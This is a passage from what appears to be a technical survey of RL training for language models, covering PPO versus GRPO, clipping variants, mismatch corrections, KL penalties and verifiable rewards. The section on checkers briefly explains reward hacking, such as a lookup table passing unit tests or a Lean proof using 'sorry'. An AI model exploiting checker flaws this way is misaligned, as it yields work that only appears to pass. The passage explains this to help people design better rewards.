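| Mathematics | Ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

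The mathematics experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems, with three runs per setting. With 4 responses per update, GRPO averaged 40.3% across five benchmarks, and the best version of PPO averaged 43.0%. With 4,096 responses per update, GRPO averaged 48.1% and the best version of PPO 48.2%.

In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model typed commands into a sandbox for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. With 128 responses per update, GRPO scored 29.1%, and the two versions of PPO scored 33.8% and 32.0%. With 512 responses, GRPO scored 32.9%, and the PPO versions scored 37.5% and 38.8%. With 2,048, all three scored within 0.6 points of each other.

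Each terminal result comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues evaluated every model eight times, but this measures only the noise in testing, not the variation between training runs. At 512 responses, one version of PPO scored 4.3 points higher than the other on the validation tasks but lower on the benchmarks. PPO beat GRPO in all four comparisons at the smaller batch sizes, so its advantage there is believable, but the batch size at which GRPO matches it is uncertain.

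Group size may explain some of PPO's lead. GRPO always took 16 responses per terminal task, so a batch of 128 responses covered only 8 tasks, while PPO's covered 128. Being able to take one response per task is a real benefit of a critic, but GRPO might have done better with smaller groups. Wei and colleagues checked the choice of group size for mathematics and the control tasks, but not for terminal tasks.

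The critics also had information that the policy did not. In mathematics, they received the correct answer and a written solution, so training still used written reasoning. Accuracy without this information was within 0.3 points on the benchmarks. In the terminal tasks, the critics received the hidden tests and the target state, and there is no comparison with critics that lacked them.

PPO with 128 responses slightly outscored GRPO with 512 on terminal tasks while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, but even including those, PPO used less than half as many as GRPO. With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. The experiments used the same learning rate at every batch size, which Li and colleagues found inefficient, so retuning it could change the points at which one method overtakes the other.

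### Critics return for long tasks

Early attempts to train reasoning models with PPO often failed because of the critic. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes two causes. Developers usually started the critic from a reward model, which made its early predictions biased. And with λ below 1, the final reward counts less for earlier tokens, so it has little effect on the start of a long response. At λ = 0.95, its weight 100 tokens earlier is only 0.6%.

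VC-PPO dealt with the first problem by pretraining the critic, and with the second by using separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built on it by moving λ closer to 1 for longer responses, so that the reward still reaches the beginning of the response. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with VAPO's seven additions to PPO gave better results on AIME 2024 than GRPO or DAPO. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell how much the critic itself contributed. VAPO also used batches of 512, and in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs GRPO had caught up with most versions of PPO by the time batches reached 1,024.

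For agents, the main argument for a critic is that training doesn't have to wait for a whole group of responses. A group is complete only when its slowest response has finished, and by then the model may have changed since it wrote the others. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SAO, which takes one response per task, uses an improved critic, and can train on each response as soon as it is ready. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) adopts SAO for the same reason, and also because running every attempt in its own software container is expensive. The drawbacks it lists are having to tune clipping limits for each task and to train a critic. SAO used batches of 128, a size at which critics did well in the terminal tasks.

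In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released *GLM-5.2*, a model for long coding and research tasks with a million-token context. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the new tasks ran so long that Z.ai divided each attempt into pieces, which it could not easily average, so it switched to PPO with a critic. Averaging is awkward here because a group average compares responses to the same question, while the third piece of one attempt and the third piece of another start from different situations. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the model's techniques, together with compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work.

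This gives a reason to use a critic but doesn't measure how much the critic helps. *Li²SAO* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It attributes SAO's slow start to a critic that has not yet learned to predict rewards, so its method begins with group comparisons and switches to single responses once the critic is accurate enough. A trained critic then assigned credit along long sequences of tool use, but on questions answered in a single turn, it gained little over using one baseline for the whole response.

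### Step credit from shared openings

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026; first posted in September 2025) argues that GRPO already gives credit to individual steps. When several responses begin with the same tokens, their advantages for those tokens add up to the same total as if every shared token had received the average reward of the responses that contain it, minus the group mean. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group.

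The five responses that begin with "17 × 20 is 340" have an average reward of 0.2, against 0.25 for the whole group. Dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation gives each copy of the opening an effective advantage of −0.12, or −0.58 across all five, the same total as before. In effect, the group estimates how promising an opening is from the responses that continue it, as a critic would. This estimate avoids a critic's bias but is based on very few samples.

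Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured how often responses in a group shared openings that produced step credit. With groups of six, 99.8% of 6,700 groups did, and with groups of 36, all 1,100 did. One shared token at the start can be enough to count, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. A more useful measure is the share of each response that overlapped with another, which rose sharply as the validation reward levelled off. But once a response differs from all the others, every later token gets the advantage of the whole response. Two agents may differ from their first command, so step credit is likely to be scarcest in the long tasks for which developers want critics.

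An opening shared by five responses counts five times, which Sullivan and Koller consider a flaw. Their λ-GRPO (unrelated to the λ in GAE) divides by the number of copies. In the example, this reduces the push against "17 × 20 is 340" from −0.58 to −0.12. However, common openings appear more often in the sample because the policy is more likely to write them, and the policy gradient relies on those frequencies. After the division, the update no longer estimates the gradient of the expected reward.

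λ-GRPO may still work better than GRPO in practice. Across two small models, each trained with and without a KL penalty, it beat GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps on average. The largest gain was for the Qwen model without the penalty, which averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. The same model scored 51.8% before this training, so part of that gap comes from GRPO lowering its score.

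## Why training becomes unstable and what steadies it

The policy gradient is an average over responses that the current policy generated. In practice, training systems nearly always train on slightly outdated responses, because generating new ones takes a lot of compute. If the policy that generated the responses differs too much from the one being trained, the updates become noisy or biased, and a run that has improved for days can collapse.

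### How responses go out of date

The simplest cause of instability is making several updates from one batch of responses. *DAPO*'s training system samples 16 responses to each of 512 questions, splits these 8,192 responses into 16 parts and makes one update from each part. By the last update, the policy has changed 15 times since it generated the responses.

Generation can also overlap with training. In PipelineRL, some GPUs generate responses continuously while others train, and the generating GPUs receive new parameters even in the middle of a response. One response can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which describes a model trained with 44 machines for generation and 16 for updates, reports that steps took more than twice as long without these mid-response updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri,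 Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared PipelineRL with the older practice of finishing a whole batch before training. Both reached similar final accuracy, but PipelineRL needed much less computation. It worked best when training could run at most eight steps ahead of generation.

Finally, training uses separate programs to generate text quickly (such as vLLM) and to compute gradients (such as Megatron). Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. As a result, even the first update after sampling is not quite an ordinary policy gradient step.

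### The probability ratio

Importance sampling corrects for outdated responses by reweighting them. For any quantity $f(y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]$$

A response that the current policy would write twice as often as the old one counts double. The correction is exact on average, but the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios of all its tokens:

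$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

Small differences between tokens' ratios and 1 compound over a long response, because the response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most tokens' probabilities change by about 5% or less. The average ratio of a response must be 1, but the median is 0.29 for responses of 1,000 tokens and about 0.000004 for responses of 10,000. Almost every long response then gets a weight near zero, and a few get enormous weights.

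GRPO avoids the product by multiplying each token's gradient by only that token's own ratio. This corrects for the probability of choosing the next token but not for the probability of having reached the text before it, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The resulting gradient estimate is biased but far less noisy than one that uses the product.

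### Clipping, case by case

Clipping limits how much a token can gain from repeated updates on the same batch. Its effect depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the ratio has risen or fallen. The table uses advantages of +1 and −1 and the usual limit of 0.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2 | None, as the token has risen enough |
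| +1 | 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 | Still pushes the token up |
| −1 | 0.5 | min(−0.5, −0.8) = −0.8 | None, as the token has fallen enough |
| −1 | 1.5 | min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5 | Still pushes the token down |

In the second and fourth rows, the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, usually because updates for other tokens changed the parameters they share. Clipping leaves the gradient in place so that training can undo the change. In the fourth row, the token's weight in the update grows with the ratio and has no upper limit, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 20 gets 20 times its normal weight.

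Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. It removes a token's gradient only after the token has crossed the limit, and updates for other tokens can still push it further. *OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) replaced the abrupt cut-off with a loss that fades smoothly to zero. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on human preferences, with three runs per method, the smooth loss raised PPO's average reward-model score from 0.195 to 0.500 but lowered GRPO's slightly, from 0.488 to 0.457. It did not consistently reduce GRPO's drift from the sampling policy, so the abrupt cut-off is probably not the main problem.

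### Entropy collapse

The same relative limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above 1, so clipping never limits its increase. *DAPO* found that the tokens whose increase was clipped had an average probability below 0.2.

The limit resets with each batch, so a rare token can still become common. But if its probability grows 20% per batch, it takes 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and only if the policy samples the token in a good response each time, while the probabilities of common tokens can rise freely.

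This contributes to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Some decline is natural, because training moves probability towards whatever earns a reward. In *DAPO*'s first runs with PPO and GRPO, however, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Identical responses get identical rewards, which makes these groups unanimous. The policy then mostly repeats one approach and rarely samples others that might work better.

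Very high entropy is harmful too, because the policy starts to write gibberish and repeat itself. *DAPO* reports the best results when entropy rose slowly during training.

### DAPO's four changes

ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO in March 2025, after plain GRPO had brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to only 30% on the AIME 2024 contest. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. DAPO makes four changes to GRPO:

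- It raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because a looser one would let training push rare tokens to zero.
- Dynamic sampling replaces unanimous groups, as described earlier.
- The loss averages over all tokens in a group instead of first averaging within each response, so that long, repetitive responses no longer get off lightly.
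- Responses that run over length receive a gradual penalty.

The last change deals with a noisy reward. Training cuts off a response that exceeds the maximum length, and the checker then marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The developers first left such responses out of the loss. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly to −1 at 20,480. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 after the penalty.

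| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + cut-off responses left out | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + average over tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The final model beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. The effects of the individual changes are harder to judge from the table, because each row builds on the one before. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score by 8 points, but it might have raised it less if added first. The higher clipping limit, the best-known part of DAPO, added only 2 points, and the handling of overlong responses added 9 in two stages. The contest is so small that a gap of a point or two is weak evidence, even with 32 attempts at each problem.

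### GSPO and one ratio per response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame GRPO's instability on the token ratios themselves. They worked on Alibaba's Qwen models and saw collapses that they could not reverse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping limits or the questions. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

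$$\bar\rho_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

Clipping then keeps or drops whole responses. The limits have to be tiny because an average over thousands of tokens barely moves. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and nothing else changes. The response's ratio becomes 1.0007, so if its advantage is positive, clipping drops all 1,000 tokens, whereas GRPO would drop only the token that changed.

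The theoretical part of the case for GSPO is flawed because it would also rule out the ordinary policy gradient. Importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, and Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO's ratios can't correct for the difference between the old and current policies because training draws only one token at each position. The ordinary policy gradient also draws one token at each position and relies on averaging across the batch.

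Mixture-of-experts models provide a stronger argument. Each layer in these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A slight change in the parameters can make the router pick different experts, which changes the token's probability abruptly. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, each update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. Token ratios then swing widely, while their average over a response stays fairly steady.

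GRPO could train this model properly only with Routing Replay, which records the experts that the old policy used and makes the current policy reuse them when computing the ratios. Routing Replay takes extra memory and communication and may keep the model from using its full capacity. GSPO trained stably without it. In the main comparison, with four updates per batch and the same amount of computation, GSPO did better than GRPO with Routing Replay on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The comparison covers only one model, although Zheng and colleagues tuned GRPO's clipping limits. Qwen also credits GSPO with part of the performance of its released Qwen3 models.

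GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's gradients are noisy, but the stricter clipping could also explain the faster learning. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a Qwen3 model of the same size by removing GSPO's ratio from the gradient and keeping its clipping. The learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped. This is expected given GSPO's clipping limits, since a ratio between 0.9997 and 1.0004 hardly changes a gradient.

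*HISPO* (2026) notes that GSPO has the drawback of treating the whole chain of reasoning as one unit. If the probabilities of a few tokens change too much, the policy can fail to learn anything from the rest of the response.

### CISPO and the tokens that clipping drops

The Chinese company MiniMax instead stopped dropping tokens. GRPO had failed to bring out long reasoning in its reasoning model, and the company traced this to clipping. According to *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the points where the model reconsiders its approach. The base model rarely wrote them, so their ratios jumped after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the other 15 updates on the same batch. DAPO's higher limit helped too little with so many updates.

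MiniMax's method, CISPO, clips the ratio but keeps the gradient:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\operatorname{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,c)\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means training treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number, and $c$ is the upper limit. If $c$ is 2, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 2, whereas under GRPO it contributes nothing. A token with a negative advantage and the same ratio also gets a weight of 2, compared with 5 under GRPO. CISPO therefore also limits the weight in the fourth row of the clipping table, where GRPO does not. Lambert describes CISPO as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

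The drawback is that, without a cut-off, every update on the batch further raises the probability of any token with a positive advantage, so stability depends on other settings, such as the learning rate. MiniMax also describes a general version with a mask that can restore PPO's cut-offs.

In a test that used DAPO's base model and training questions, CISPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 and matched DAPO's accuracy in half the training steps. MiniMax has kept using CISPO, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a version for training agents.

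### DPPO, a limit on the shift in probability

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) keeps the idea of a cut-off but changes what it measures. Its method, DPPO, multiplies each token's gradient by a mask:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } d_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first condition holds when the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favours. In the second, $d_t$ measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next token have moved, and $\delta$ is the limit on $d_t$. Replacing $d_t$ with $|\rho_t-1|$ recovers PPO's clipping.

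Comparing the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of computing resources, so DPPO uses an approximation. The simplest version measures only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With the limit $\delta$ set to 0.05 for illustration, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.06, whereas ordinary clipping would stop it at 0.012. A token at 0.9 could fall only to 0.85, instead of 0.72. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also argues for this limit because limits on ratios are too strict for rare tokens, which are often exploratory, and too lenient for common ones.

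DPPO still uses one limit for every position in the response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against this because a shift in the first few tokens can change everything that follows, while the same shift near the end changes very little.

### When the two programs disagree

MiniMax found that the mismatch between generating and training software kept the reward from rising at all. The probabilities computed by the two programs had a correlation of roughly 0.9. The error came mainly from the model's last layer, and computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99. *INTELLECT-3* reports that the mismatch can crash a run several days in.

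MiniMax had two further practical problems. Most gradients in its run were smaller than $10^{-14}$. The optimiser's standard settings add $10^{-8}$ to the number it divides by, which shrinks the steps from such small gradients almost to nothing, so MiniMax lowered that constant to $10^{-15}$. Some responses also got stuck repeating themselves, and their large gradients risked destabilising the run. The system now stops a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each have a probability above 0.99.

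More precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, so many systems also correct for it. Let $u$ be a token's probability in the training software and $v$ its probability in the generating software, both with the parameters that wrote the response. The mismatch ratio is $\kappa=u/v$, and it multiplies the token's gradient separately from $\rho$, which tracks the updates made since. Using $\kappa$ unchanged is correct on average, but a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate the update. There are two common ways to limit them:

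- Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the ratio, so anything above $C$ counts as $C$.
- IcePop drops tokens whose ratio is too high or too low and leaves the others unchanged.

IcePop comes from *Every Step Evolves* (Ling Team, 2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T. The team set the ratio limits at 0.5 and 5. Gradients and the mismatch grew rapidly during training with plain GRPO but stayed under control with IcePop. On a smaller model, IcePop also scored clearly higher than TIS on AIME 2025. The Ling Team says the remaining mismatch is still a hidden source of instability. *INTELLECT-3* uses a similar two-sided rule and also discards a whole response if any token's ratio falls below 0.00001.

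Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on the ratio targets the wrong tokens. They rewrite the ratio as

$$\kappa=u+(1-u)\,o,\qquad o=\frac{u/(1-u)}{v/(1-v)}$$

where $o$ compares the odds that the two programs give the token. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of 3. If $u$ is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8, but if $u$ is 0.99, it is only 1.02. A cap of 2 would therefore catch the first token and miss the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. In their measurements, the disagreement in odds hardly depended on how confident the model was.

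Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), instead caps the odds factor at 3.3. This is the same as capping $\kappa$ at $1+2.3(1-u)$, which is 3.07 for the first token and 1.023 for the second. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, with three runs per method. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
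|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Full ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| More precise 16-bit format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Correcting the mismatch clearly helped the first model. CIS came first on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the same as the variation between runs. GSPO's results differed most between models. It did not improve the smallest Qwen model but came second on the largest, which is the kind its developers designed it for.

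Whether a correction lowers high ratios or raises low ones matters more than the choice between good methods. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so only those need a limit. When Yu and colleagues also raised very low ratios, the first model's average fell to 6.0%, far below its score before training. A cap of 1.13 was too tight and did almost as badly, with an average of 8.9%.

### The KL penalty

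Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can still drift far over many batches. The KL penalty limits that drift by comparing the policy with a fixed reference model.

The exact KL divergence at each position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so GRPO estimates it from the sampled token. With $r$ as the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, the simplest estimate is $-\log r$. This is right on average but often negative. GRPO's version, $r-\log r-1$, adds $r-1$, which averages to zero when the current policy samples the token, because

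$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}-1\right)=1-1=0$$

The average therefore stays the same, but no single estimate can be negative. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193. The simple estimate is 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second, while GRPO's estimate is 0.095 for the first and 0.584 for the second. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both estimates average 0.193.

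The gradient is less well behaved than the estimate. As shown earlier, the penalty adds $\beta(r-1)$ to a token's advantage. This is usually small, but if the policy has lowered a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001, $r$ is 1,000, and with DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.04 the penalty adds about 40. The policy will rarely sample that token, but when it does, the penalty far outweighs the reward. On average, this gradient also minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, which penalises the policy for no longer doing something the reference model does often.

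Many recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and the penalty discourages that. CISPO has no penalty either, Ring-1T was trained with the penalty's weight at zero, and Khatri and colleagues left it out of their baseline. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. *DAPO*'s ablation doesn't test this choice, so it doesn't show how much the penalty would have helped or hurt.

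The penalty makes more sense when the policy should keep most of its earlier behaviour. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (*MDP-GRPO*, 2026) trained models of 2 and 3 billion parameters to follow several formatting rules at once while preserving their general knowledge. Their optional penalty is weaker for above-average responses and stronger for the rest, so the policy can change more freely when it is improving. Khatri and colleagues also mention ProRL, a long training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used a KL penalty and periodic resets to stay stable.

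### Which changes raise final performance

A change that helps after 100 steps may only bring forward gains that training would have made anyway. Khatri and colleagues tried to tell the two apart with more than 400,000 GPU hours of experiments, which led to a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to the accuracy $R$ of each run after an amount of computation $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

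Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that gives half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 2 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU hours, a run makes 80% of its total gain by 4,000 hours and 94% by 8,000.

The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured accuracy on 1,000 questions held out from the same dataset. Three repeated runs suggested that the error in the ceiling was about 0.02. The first experiments started from a baseline close to GRPO with DAPO's clipping and changed one thing at a time.

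| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's clipping | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Unanimous groups left out of the average | Higher ceiling |
| Questions dropped once the policy solves 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
| PipelineRL | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
| Different division of the advantages | Little effect on either |

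Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options and removed them one by one, in runs of 16,000 GPU hours each. Most of the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Going back to DAPO's loss gave a similar ceiling but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the share of the gain made by four times the midpoint would fall from 94% to 92%.

This is probably because several of these changes fix the same fault. Precise arithmetic makes the probability ratios more accurate, and CISPO limits the damage from inaccurate ones, so a recipe with one needs the other less. Concluding that either is unnecessary would be risky, because the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the full recipe but helped a much larger mixture-of-experts model. CISPO was also much less sensitive than DAPO to the exact clipping limit.

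Changes outside the loss affected the performance ceiling more clearly. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy, and so did using larger batches. A short test would therefore have made the lower limit and smaller batches look better. The mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the computation.

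The curves also predicted longer runs well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours of the largest run closely predicted its accuracy at 100,000 hours. This worked only for stable recipes, and the fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours.

Later work keeps the distinction between ceiling and speed but doesn't always classify factors the same way. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (June 2026) lists data, checker quality, response length and model architecture among the factors that can raise the ceiling, and the loss and numerical precision among those that mostly affect speed. This classification agrees with the experiments on the full recipe but not with those on the baseline, where changing precision alone raised the ceiling by 0.09.

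The ceiling can be hard to estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) fitted similar curves to the training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. The estimated ceiling was 36% on AIME 2024 but 100% on both MATH500 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, fitted the results about as well.

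## Rewards from automatic checkers

Steady updates are useful only if the rewards are correct, because over a long run the policy learns to produce whatever the checker rewards, including responses it rewards by mistake.

### Answers, tests and proofs

Answer checkers differ in how much they standardise an answer before comparing it with the key. A plain text comparison treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, while a program that can do algebra accepts both.

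Unit tests run code on a few inputs, so code that is wrong on every other input can still pass. The Fibonacci tests in the first section check for outputs of 0, 1 and 55, so a lookup table with only those three numbers would get the full reward.

Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step, so a proof with a gap fails. But if someone mistranslates the question into a formal statement, a valid proof of the wrong statement still earns the reward. Lean also accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof with only a warning, so the training system has to reject any proof that contains it.

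DeepSeek used answer matching and code tests to reward R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward that gives equal weight to accuracy and format, where the format part checks that the model puts its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because the policy might exploit the reward model's mistakes, and because retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero mixed languages. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

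### When the checker is wrong

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to "What is 3 ÷ 4?" and four are correct. Three of the correct responses end in 0.75, which is the form in the answer key, and one ends in 3/4. The table compares a checker that can parse fractions with one that only compares text.

| Responses | Advantage, good checker | Advantage, text comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Three ending in 0.75 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
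| One ending in 3/4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Four wrong | −1.00 | −0.77 |

The mistake changes all eight advantages because it lowers the group mean and changes the standard deviation. The wrong responses' advantages become less negative, and those of the other correct responses increase.

The damage depends on the other responses in the group. If the response with the fraction was the only correct one, all eight get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. If all eight were correct, the response with the fraction gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Rejecting a correct response therefore does the most harm on questions that the policy almost always answers correctly. If the checker accepts a single wrong response on a question that the policy almost never answers correctly, that response gets +2.65.

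How much of this can training tolerate? Suppose the checker accepts a share $a$ of correct responses and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the same on every question. If the policy's true success rate is $p$, the expected reward is

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

and its gradient is $(a-b)$ times the gradient of $p$. With 90% of correct responses accepted and 10% of wrong ones, the plain policy gradient keeps its direction and loses a fifth of its size. It vanishes when $a$ equals $b$ and reverses when $a$ is smaller. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found this boundary in experiments that added artificial noise to the rewards for programming tasks. On the right side of it, noise mostly slowed learning down.

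That is reassuring only about random errors. If a checker always rejects fractions, the policy learns to write decimals, which is harmless. But if it always accepts a certain kind of wrong response, the policy learns to produce that kind, and more samples reinforce this.

### Partial credit

With an all-or-nothing reward, a small model facing a hard task produces many unanimous groups. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested partial credit on a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards:

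- Exact match pays 1 if the answer equals a reference answer word for word, and 0 otherwise.
- Token-F1 pays for overlapping words. If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", two of its three words are right and it has found both reference words. The harmonic mean of 2/3 and 1 is 0.8.
- The floored version of token-F1 also pays 0.1 for an answer with no overlap, provided its format is valid.

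Each reward was tested in three GRPO training runs with different random seeds, using groups of five responses. The best run raised the average exact-match score on seven benchmarks from 9.2% to 35.2%. After equal amounts of training, the exact-match reward produced the worst results with every random seed, even when the models were scored by exact match.

The natural explanation is unanimous groups, in which every response gets the same reward. At a success rate of 9%, about 62% of groups of five contain no exact match. Jayadas and colleagues found that only some of their measurements during training fit a proposed explanation, so the result is better supported than its explanation, though it comes from a single model.

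Partial credit can make results worse. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of research agents with at least 3 billion parameters in which token-F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving final answers. Token-F1 outperformed exact match only after the researchers added a penalty. Nobody yet knows what causes this collapse, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model avoided it even without the floor.

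For requests with several formatting rules, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues set the reward to the share of rules that the response follows. A response that follows five of six rules earns 0.83, although a program that needs all six may not be able to use it.

GRPO's normalisation adds another problem, because it discards the absolute level of the rewards. If seven responses keep five rules and one keeps six, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. If seven keep none and one keeps a single rule, the advantages are exactly the same. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues therefore mix in a second advantage that compares each response with a fixed target, half of the $C$ rules:

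$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{C}\,\left(R_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With four rules, a response that follows all of them gets +2 and one that follows none gets −2, even when every response in the group scores the same. The full method, which also varies the sampling temperature and limits the size of the advantages, raised strict rule-following by up to 5% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Several rewards in one sum

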